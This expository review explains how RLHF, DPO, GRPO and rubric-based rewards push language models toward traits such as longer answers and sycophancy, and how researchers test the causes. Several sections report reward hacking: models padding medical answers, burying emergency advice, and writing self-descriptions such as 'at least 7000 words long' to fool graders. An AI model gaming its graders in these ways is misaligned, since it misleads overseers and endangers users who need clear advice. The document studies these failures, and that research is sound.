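# How Reward Proxies Show in the Behaviour of RLHF-Trained Language Models

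## How a reward can leave a trace in a model's answers, and how the cause is tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a measure learned from human preferences. Developers turned to it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. OpenAI presented it as crucial to the first ChatGPT, and most chat models since have been trained with some version of it.

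RLHF-trained models tend to write at length, agree with the person asking, sound sure of themselves, break their answers into bullet points and add caveats. A common explanation is that training rewards something easier to detect than quality, and the model learns to produce it. This explanation sounds plausible for every one of these habits, even opposing ones such as sounding sure and adding caveats, so each habit needs its own evidence. Judging that evidence takes some knowledge of how the training works.

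### From raw text to a trained assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz sheet.

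Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to answer questions. Developers collect questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, was trained on around 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, a later model with a fully public recipe, was trained on about a million, most of them written by other language models.

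Preferences come in next. For a given prompt, a labeller compares two answers and picks one, which makes a preference pair. Developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, to give the chosen answer the higher score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

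P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, labellers should be equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores one point higher, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula, using pairs that don't record the reasons for those choices.

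The last step is preference optimisation. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular shortcut, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model, although Lambert stresses that it fits an implicit one. Many current recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

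Preference optimisation trains a model on a grade for the whole answer, so the model can learn anything that affects the grade, including tone and layout, whereas SFT gives it a particular text to copy.

### How a small reward becomes a large habit

A policy that chased the score alone would soon find strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for drifting away from the model it started as:

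maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take each answer the policy writes, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever give. The number β is the price of drift. A low price means strong optimisation pressure, so it is convenient to define pressure as 1/β. (Notation varies between papers, and some use β for the pressure itself.)

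This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. For a single prompt, the aim is to maximise the average of r − β log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(π / (π₀ e^(r/β))). The product π₀ e^(r/β) does not sum to one over all possible answers, but dividing it by its own sum, Z, makes it a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus log Z, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is

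π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(pressure × reward) / Z

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to the 2000s and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

In the ideal case, then, training only changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give. It multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

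Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers have some trait, such as an opening compliment, and that the trait earns one extra reward point, all else equal. The odds of the trait are 20 to 80, or 0.25. At pressure 2, the odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, to about 1.85, so 65% of answers have the trait. At pressure 4, 93% would. The preference doesn't have to be strong. A trait that earns half a point also reaches 65% at pressure 4, and the Bradley-Terry formula assigns half a point when labellers favour the trait in only 62% of comparisons.

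How far a reward shifts a trait depends heavily on how often the starting model shows it. With the same one-point bonus at pressure 2, a trait that begins at 1% of answers rises only to about 7%, and one that begins at 90% rises only to 98.5%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for any yes-or-no trait, the shift is proportional to the share of answers with the trait multiplied by the share without it, so a reward can shift the trait most when the starting model gives a mix of answers with and without it.

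Because of the exponential, the effect of a one-point bonus depends on how hard the training pushes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every score at a fixed β is the same as doubling the pressure, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. Repeated training also increases the pressure. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds that each use the previous round's policy as the new starting model act, in theory, like one round at k times the pressure.

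The other complication is that the average reward does not always predict whether a trait will become more common. Imagine that every answer without the trait scores 0, while nine in ten answers with it score −0.5 and the tenth scores 3. Answers with the trait then score 0.15 points lower on average. At a pressure of 0.1, the trait's share of answers falls slightly from 20%. At a pressure of 2, it rises to 91% because the few answers that score 3 are weighted so heavily. Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward gap determines the direction of change only when pressure is weak.

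A reward model can also affect the answers users see without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. If 20% of the model's answers have the trait and these always outscore the others, the user gets an answer with the trait 59% of the time with best-of-4 and 83% of the time with best-of-8. This is useful for research because the underlying model doesn't change, so if the trait becomes more common as N grows, a training algorithm can't be causing the increase.

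Real training only approximates the formula, because reward models learn from a limited number of pairs and PPO stops well short of the optimum. The formula is a guide to the direction and rough size of a shift, so it is not very surprising when a measured shift differs from it.

### Why a trait does not prove its cause

A proxy criterion is a feature, such as length, that the reward favours as a stand-in for the quality people wanted. A behavioural signature is the measurable shift in a policy's outputs that a given proxy criterion would produce. If the reward favours length itself, answers should get longer even where one line is enough, whereas a reward for thoroughness would lengthen only some answers. The more specific the predicted signature, the stronger the evidence for that proxy if the signature is found.

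Reward models easily learn proxy criteria. Suppose labellers tend to choose the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer tends to be longer. A reward for accuracy and a reward for length then fit the labellers' choices about equally well. Lamparth and colleagues note that collecting more pairs of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. Other features are correlated too. An answer that sounds confident may also be longer, so a reward for one can be mistaken for a reward for the other.

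All of this shows that a reward could produce a trait, but not that it did, because at least five other things could also have produced it.

Pretraining text is the earliest source of these traits. People on the internet hedge, flatter and ramble, and a base model learns to do the same. Preference optimisation scales tendencies the model already has, so pretraining has some part in every trait, and researchers usually argue about how much the later stages added.

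The next possible cause is the examples used in SFT. A model trained to imitate a million long, bulleted answers will write long, bulleted answers whatever reward is used afterwards. If another chat model wrote the examples, as with most of Tülu 3's, the trait may have come from the reward used to train that model. Tracing a trait to SFT therefore rules out the model's own preference training as the source, but doesn't settle whether a reward originally caused it.

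System prompts, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, can produce a trait without further training. In 2023 users mocked chat models for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and many blamed too much RLHF. Lambert disagrees, arguing that such refusals also reflected how the companies had deployed the models, including their system prompts.

The training algorithm can also favour a trait that the reward ignores, such as length. The clearest case is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the policy write several answers to one question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Its usual form divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so wrong answers tend to get longer. *Understanding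 R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) makes this argument and points to the same division in open-source PPO code. Right answers tend to get shorter, because short ones gain more per token. Whether answers grow or shrink overall therefore depends on how often the policy is right, according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026).

Finally, users may benefit from the trait. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) concedes that a longer answer may simply be more informative. In that case, the reward did cause the trait, and it was appropriate to reward it. Tests that trace a trait's origin can't show whether it helps users, so researchers also have to measure whether people got more out of the answers.

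These causes can act together, which makes much of the early evidence hard to interpret. Shapira and colleagues say that most of the early evidence on sycophancy (agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy) is observational and leaves unclear whether the reward, the algorithm or an interaction between them drives the change.

### Five tests

Stage comparison measures a trait in successive checkpoints (saved copies) of one model: base, SFT, preference optimisation and release. If the trait is already at full strength after SFT, the preference stage did not introduce it. The comparison cannot isolate which part of a stage caused a change, since the data, the objective and often the algorithm change together. It also requires developers to publish their intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three such base models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus. OLMo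 3 is especially useful because one of its lines applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for the design, using the same three sycophancy benchmarks at every checkpoint of three open model families.

Base models are hard to compare with later checkpoints because they do not reliably answer questions. Yang and colleagues gave base checkpoints a plain question-and-answer layout on one benchmark, and on another they discarded outputs in which the model went on to make up its own questions, so the base scores come from a different prompt or a filtered sample. *The One-Word Census* (2026) notes that part of any jump from base to SFT comes from the model learning to answer at all. It therefore measures the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, which does not require the model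 to write one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) similarly measures the probability that each checkpoint assigns to a fixed set of texts.

Comparisons between training stages can also mislead in two other ways. First, percentage points are a poor measure of how strongly a stage rewards a trait. The same reward bonus that lifts a trait from 20% to 65% lifts it from 90% to only 98.5%, so a small rise late in training can come from a strong reward. Second, the preference stage of an open model may contain no human preferences. Lambert reports that for OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, the "chosen" answers come from a large Qwen model and the "rejected" ones from a very small one. If a trait doesn't change during that stage, that is little evidence of what human labellers would have rewarded.

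Replacing the reward is closer to a true experiment. The researcher keeps the starting model, prompts and algorithm but swaps in a reward based only on the suspected feature, as Singhal and colleagues did with length. If the trait and its side effects appear, rewarding that feature is enough to produce them. The original reward could have worked the same way, but this experiment doesn't prove that it did. Subtracting the feature from the original reward tests that more directly, but Lamparth and colleagues warn that the pressure may move to a correlated feature, so the researcher has to track several traits at once.

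Either version needs a control run with random rewards. If a trait grows just as much in that run, the reward being tested contributed little to it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random updates can still reinforce behaviour that the starting model already has. How often this happens is in dispute, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) sets out the conflicting findings.

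Counterfactual pairs test the reward model by itself. The researcher takes an answer, produces a second version that differs, as far as possible, in only one trait, and compares the two scores. A consistent gap means that the reward model rewards the trait, whatever the policy later does. Finding no gap over many pairs is evidence against a direct reward. Changing only one trait is difficult, since a language model asked to make an answer more formal may also correct its spelling. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting the second version to restore the original trait, then comparing the two rewritten versions, so that both carry the rewriter's incidental changes. The test cannot show what happens under optimisation, because the policy will come to write answers unlike those in the test set. In the earlier example, a trait with a negative average gap ended up in 91% of answers. Best-of-N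 sampling can check for such effects with little compute.

Researchers can also analyse the preference data from which the reward model learned. The simplest analysis counts how often the chosen answer is the longer one. A better analysis controls for other factors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for example, relates features of answers to people's ratings after accounting for the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Such analysis can show that the reward model could have learned a bias from the data, but not that labellers wanted a feature such as length for its own sake, since the longer answer may also have been the better one.

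Simple counts of labellers' choices can even get the direction of a reward's bias wrong. Suppose labellers compare one flattering answer with ten plain ones, and they prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time against nine of them but only 1% of the time against the tenth. The flattering answer wins most of the comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.4 points over each of the nine and a deficit of 4.6 points against the tenth, so on average it scores slightly below the plain answers. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that the direction depends on how lopsided the choices are in pairs where only one answer has the trait.

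The simplest test is to run the same model with and without its system prompt. If the trait disappears when the prompt is removed, training alone does not explain it. If the trait stays, it is in the model's weights, but the comparison does not show which training stage put it there. Suppressing a trait with a new instruction does not show what caused it, since a model can follow "be brief" whatever made it long-winded. System prompts also matter when comparing training stages. The SFT and DPO checkpoints of one OLMo 3 line come with different default system prompts, so running each with its default changes the training stage and the instruction at the same time. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) therefore runs each checkpoint with both prompts.

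## Length: what happens when the reward is only the number of words

Length is the easiest trait to test, because a program can count tokens and a researcher can use that count as the entire reward. By 2023 several teams had noticed that answers got longer after RLHF, but most dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. Singhal and colleagues ran the first thorough test of whether the reward was responsible.

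The researchers used Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, and three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack takes technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD consists of conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one prompted to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model, ran PPO from an SFT version of Llama-7B, and sampled answers to 500 new prompts.

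PPO increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack figure probably understates the change, because the researchers cut answers off at about 257 tokens and report that the Stack model tended to write without end after PPO.

### How much of the reward gain was length

The reward rose as well, so the longer answers might have been better. To find out, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. They worked out how much the average reward had risen in each bucket, then averaged those rises, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. This average is the gain in reward that remains when length stays the same.

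Suppose answers are sorted by length into just two buckets. Before training, 80% of answers are short and score 0, and 20% are long and score 1, so the average reward is 0.2. After training, 20% are short and score 0.1, and 80% are long and score 1.1, so the average is 0.9. The average reward has risen by 0.7, but short and long answers each improved by only 0.1, so only 0.1 of the gain, about 14%, is unrelated to length. The other 0.6 arose because the share of long answers, which score one point higher than short ones, grew from 20% to 80%.

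After this correction, only about 2% of the real gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack differs because its answers were already near the length limit before PPO, so the model had little to gain by writing more.

The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because few answers after PPO were as short as the SFT model's, and so few buckets contained answers from both models. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the KL penalty tripled, which kept the two models closer together. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on the first two datasets.

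The method also attributes to length any gain from the content that longer answers add. If an extra sentence adds a useful fact and the reward model favours that fact, the method counts the gain as a move to a longer bucket. The 2% therefore means that PPO hardly improved the score of WebGPT answers of a given length, though the extra words may still have been useful.

### Replacing the reward with a length target

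The next experiment kept PPO but threw away the reward model. The new reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward depends only on an answer's length, not on whether the answer is true, relevant or readable. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1. The score falls equally for answers that are too long or too short, so an answer 50% longer or shorter than L scores 0.5. The researchers set L at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all above the SFT model's average length.

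AlpacaFarm, a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared the models by picking the better of two answers. A score of 50% means the panel picked the trained model's answers as often as those of the SFT model it started from.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average length in tokens** | | | |
| SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
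| PPO, length only | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 167 | 248 | 163 |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| **Win rate against the SFT model** | | | |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO, length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward, a formula that counts tokens, did about as well by this measure as the reward model trained on thousands of preference pairs: 56%, 59% and 64% against 58%, 58% and 63%.

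The judges are language models, which tend to favour long answers. If they simply picked the longer text, any method of lengthening answers would win. To check this, Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the SFT model and submitted the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from length-only PPO but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, neither significantly different from an even split. The judges' bias toward length therefore cannot explain the whole result on those two datasets. It might on Stack, where the longest of eight won 57%.

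Length-only PPO must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused this change. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but the SFT model would rarely have written such text, so repetition incurs a larger penalty than added detail. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation, since answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew much longer and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%, but the win rates alone cannot confirm it.

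In the WebGPT column, the length-only model wrote 118 tokens on average, while the model trained on the learned reward wrote 230 and had a win rate two points higher. Rewarding length is enough to reproduce the apparent improvement, but this particular reward did not reproduce the full increase in length.

### Where the reward model's bias came from

People's choices and upvotes favoured longer answers only mildly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models greatly amplified this preference. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean the score rose in a straight line with length.

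To find an explanation, Singhal and colleagues tracked every training pair over several passes through the data and recorded the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model never learned to tell the answers apart. It became confident mostly on pairs where the labeller had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually given the longer answer the higher score. A small number of easy pairs may have taught the model a rule that it then applied everywhere. The WebGPT reward model learned little beyond this rule. It agreed with labellers on 61.5% of new pairs, while always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with them on 55.7%.

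If the reward model is the source of the extra length, repairing it should help more than adjusting PPO. The researchers tried both. To adjust PPO, they raised the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, discarded overlong answers and subtracted a penalty for length. On WebGPT, three of these changes reduced the average to between 120 and 128 tokens, still above the SFT model's 100. Judges preferred two of these shorter versions to standard PPO 48% and 49% of the time, so the loss of about a hundred tokens can't have mattered much to them. The length penalty worked only on RLCD. On the other two datasets, the reward didn't rise during training.

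The researchers' most informative fix was to remove preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length gap. On WebGPT, the new reward model was 52.6% accurate, barely better than chance. On RLCD, it still favoured length almost as strongly as before. But on Stack, its correlation with length nearly disappeared while it stayed reasonably accurate. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and the judges preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time.

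Balancing the Stack data gives better evidence about cause than the length-only experiment, which shows only that rewarding length could have produced the results. Balancing removed the suspected cause, and the effect disappeared. Another run supports the same conclusion: a reward model trained to prefer harmless answers slightly favoured short ones, probably because refusing to answer is both short and safe, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. The reward therefore explains the longer answers in these models, but they are small models from 2023, and some newer reward models penalise verbosity.

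None of this settles whether readers were worse off. A published WebGPT example asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent a long paragraph explaining why the magnet would not separate the other pairs. The choice alone would have fitted in one line, although a student might have wanted some of the explanation. A win rate does not measure the value of the right answer separately from the value of the paragraph after it.

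### Length that comes from the algorithm

DPO has no separate reward model, yet it lengthens answers too. When Singhal and colleagues tried it, WebGPT answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens and Stack answers from 203 to 248. To find out why, Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, another small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts (*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024). In the conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

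DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β log(π/π₀), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. Training widens the gap in this score between chosen and rejected answers, but only for the answers in the dataset. Park and colleagues found that the score had little or no connection with length on those answers, but that length accounted for 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote itself. They explain this by a slight preference for longer answers in the data, which grows as the model moves on to answers longer than those in the dataset, where no labelled pair corrects it.

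That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly results from how the score is calculated. The score is a sum over tokens, and when a model writes its own text, each token adds to the sum on average, for the same reason that a KL divergence is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to score higher whatever the model has learned. The models that Park and colleagues trained with a length penalty also show the correlation, although their answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length.

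The penalty itself is more informative. It assumes that an answer's reward is reduced by α for every token, which changes the DPO loss to

loss = −log σ(score gap + α × (chosen length − rejected length))

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve that turns a score gap into a probability. If the chosen answer is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so training has less left to explain. With α at 0.01, take a pair whose answers have equal scores. Ordinary DPO pushes them apart with a force of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, the force drops to 0.38, and if it is 50 tokens shorter, it rises to 0.62. Pairs in which the shorter answer won therefore count for more.

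On the conversations, a run with the penalty ended with answers almost half as long as those from ordinary DPO and with a higher win rate. The judge was GPT-4, whose preference for length should have worked against the shorter answers. An earlier study that Park and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.96 between models' win rates in such comparisons and the number of different tokens in their answers. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already nearly twice as long as the SFT model's. Its answers kept getting longer after that, but its win rate did not improve.

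Most of the extra length was therefore unnecessary. But a length penalty can shorten answers regardless of why they are long, so this experiment does not show how much of the extra length came from DPO and how much from the slight preference for longer answers in the data. Running DPO on pairs of equal length would separate the two.

The evidence on GRPO is cleaner because the reward ignores length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a model earned 1 for a correct final answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. To test the effect of GRPO's division by answer length, the team built a variant without it, called Dr. GRPO, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with each version.

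At first, answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the model solved more problems. When progress slowed, answers kept growing under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and it did not lose accuracy. The reward, questions and starting model were the same, so the difference must come from the algorithm. Dr. GRPO drops both the division by answer length and the division by the spread of rewards among the answers to a question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Dividing by length may also have caused some of the growth in the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to think harder.

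*RL in Name Only* (2025) also found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. It again shared each answer's reward or penalty among its tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that correcting the length bias did not change how training on correct answers compared in accuracy with training on incorrect ones. The bias can therefore affect how much a model writes without explaining how well it performs.

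Some of the growth in length that Singhal and colleagues measured may have come from the same flaw, because they used TRL, one of the PPO libraries that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises for dividing by answer length. The flaw is unlikely to have been the main cause, however, because PPO made answers shorter once the team had balanced the Stack data, and answers did not get longer with the harmlessness reward. A division that lengthened answers regardless of the reward would have lengthened them in those runs too.

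### Training on checklists

By 2026 researchers were also training models against rubrics. A rubric, as Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is a structured set of criteria for judging an answer. A second language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the usual reward is a weighted total:

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight of the positive criteria

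Scoring answers against written criteria uses no preference pairs, so it is related to RLHF but not a form of it. The method appeals because anyone can read the criteria and see why an answer scored well, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model. It might also seem to guard against padding, since no criterion asks for length.

The weighted total rewards padding. A medical question might have 20 equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the parent to take the baby to hospital. An answer that leaves this out loses 5% of the reward. Reminders to offer fluids and keep the room cool earn 5% each, so an answer with both reminders but no hospital advice scores higher than one that gives the hospital advice but neither reminder. Even an answer that includes the hospital advice will score higher if it adds everything else a rubric might mention.

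Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted nearly 13,000 criteria from such checklists by what each one requires. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the grader to verify a claim or confirm that something undesirable is absent carried only 8.6%.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already act as an assistant, was then trained on medical and science questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader that often accepted criteria the answer had not met. The other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader that agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak grader and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. Science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long, respectively. A lenient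 grader seems to encourage longer answers, but answers also grew under the strong grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with answers from the starting model, before rubric training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

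The judges without the rubric were told to give a conciseness score and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions would make a judge harder on long answers, which partly explains the reversal. But the judges' preferences don't fully explain the fall in factual correctness, because the trained model made more claims and more of them were wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in another experiment with medical rubrics. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on the rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed criteria for each. The score on those criteria, which they call coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. They also graded the answers for appropriateness, using criteria that practising clinicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the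 answer states an emergency referral clearly. That score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long, even though the reward penalised those over 4,096 tokens.

One prompt in the study reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call 911.

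A language model, rather than clinicians, graded the answers on both scales. Its agreement score against physicians' labels was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the starting model in medicine, one in 66% of the comparisons with a clear winner and the other in 94%. In writing, however, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and in science they disagreed, with one choosing the starting model 1% of the time and the other 90%.

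The researchers also tested the reward before any training, by editing the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item from the checklist, without saying anything useful about it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, which is no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. The reward therefore favoured the behaviour that the trained model later showed.

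The researchers also tested whether the answers got worse because they got longer. Halving the maximum length made the trained model's answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. This test was not quite fair, because the answers had grown fourfold and were still more than twice as long as the starting model's after the cut. Changing how the criteria add up gives better evidence. When the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only if the whole group was satisfied, appropriateness recovered to 34.9 without any change to the criteria's wording. Their full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions that cancel its credit, reached 36.8 with answers still more than three times as long as the starting model's. These answers were also less appropriate than the starting model's, but length clearly did not determine how bad the answers were.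 Whether the model could make up for a missing decision with easy additions mattered more.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the same problem by penalising the additions. An ordinary rubric measures recall, or how much of the desired content an answer includes, and usually penalises the rest only lightly. The researchers added a reward for precision, which requires each part of the answer to be both necessary and correct. Answers became shorter but still covered about as much of the rubric. The win rate against the starting model rose from 10.6% with the ordinary reward to 68.0% on one medical test, and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The precision reward changed which sentences earned reward, whereas the cap on Qwen3-4B's answers had limited their length.

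The grader's mistakes do more harm as training goes on. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the model every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger one. The training grader's score kept rising, while the stronger grader's score rose, peaked and then fell. The model was increasingly earning credit for criteria it had not met, because if the training grader had only been too generous by a fixed amount, its score would have fallen too.

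*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Before rubric training on science questions, the researchers used SFT to train a model on answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of the trained model's answers referred to the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length. One answer that received full marks described itself as "at least 7000 words long." When the researchers regraded such answers and told the grader to ignore unsupported claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

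In the other preparation, the model wrote its own answers and learned, token by token, what the larger model would have written next. After the same kind of rubric training, only 1.7% of its answers contained such language, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Models prepared this way also wrote longer answers than GPT-5 to the same questions, but in the answers that Wang and colleagues inspected, the extra text consisted of derivations, stated assumptions and unit checks.

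## Pairs of answers that differ in one trait: what reward models prefer

Singhal and colleagues could make length the entire reward because a program can count words. No similar formula exists for traits like flattery or jargon, so researchers usually study them by testing the reward model itself with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ in one trait.

Pairs of answers that differ in one trait take effort to make, but reading ordinary answers and guessing why a reward model scored one higher is unreliable. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They checked each explanation by adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of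 GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks. Clumsy edits may account for some of the failures, but plausible explanations were clearly not always correct.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Comparing average scores can mislead too. Suppose a researcher tests whether a reward model favours positive film reviews, but the negative reviews in the test set contain more typos. The positive reviews may score higher only because the reward model penalises typos. The correlations between score and length that Singhal and colleagues measured have the same weakness.

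GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only the trait, so *RATE* has it write two versions of the same answer, one with the trait and one without, and compares those.

The researchers tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changed its score, which it should not. They misspelled words only in the reviews that started with one. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the corrected version to begin with "It", the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect, zero. Across all the reviews, comparing average scores or using a single rewrite produced a false penalty that grew as the researchers added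 typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

The method assumes that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of incidental change whether it adds or removes the trait, and that those changes affect the score equally in both versions. The first assumption is less plausible for length, because a longer answer needs extra content. Some answers also have no sensible version with the trait. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive, and then rewrite it again to be negative, it produced a question about clothes that were "frustratingly square."

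For several leading reward models of the time, the estimated effect of length was much smaller when measured with two rewrites than when measured by comparing averages. *RATE* concludes that much of the reported "length bias" may be an artefact of comparing averages. A correlation between score and length is therefore weak evidence that a model rewards length itself. This doesn't overturn the PPO results, in which balancing the preference data changed how much the policy wrote.

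### Where people and reward models disagree

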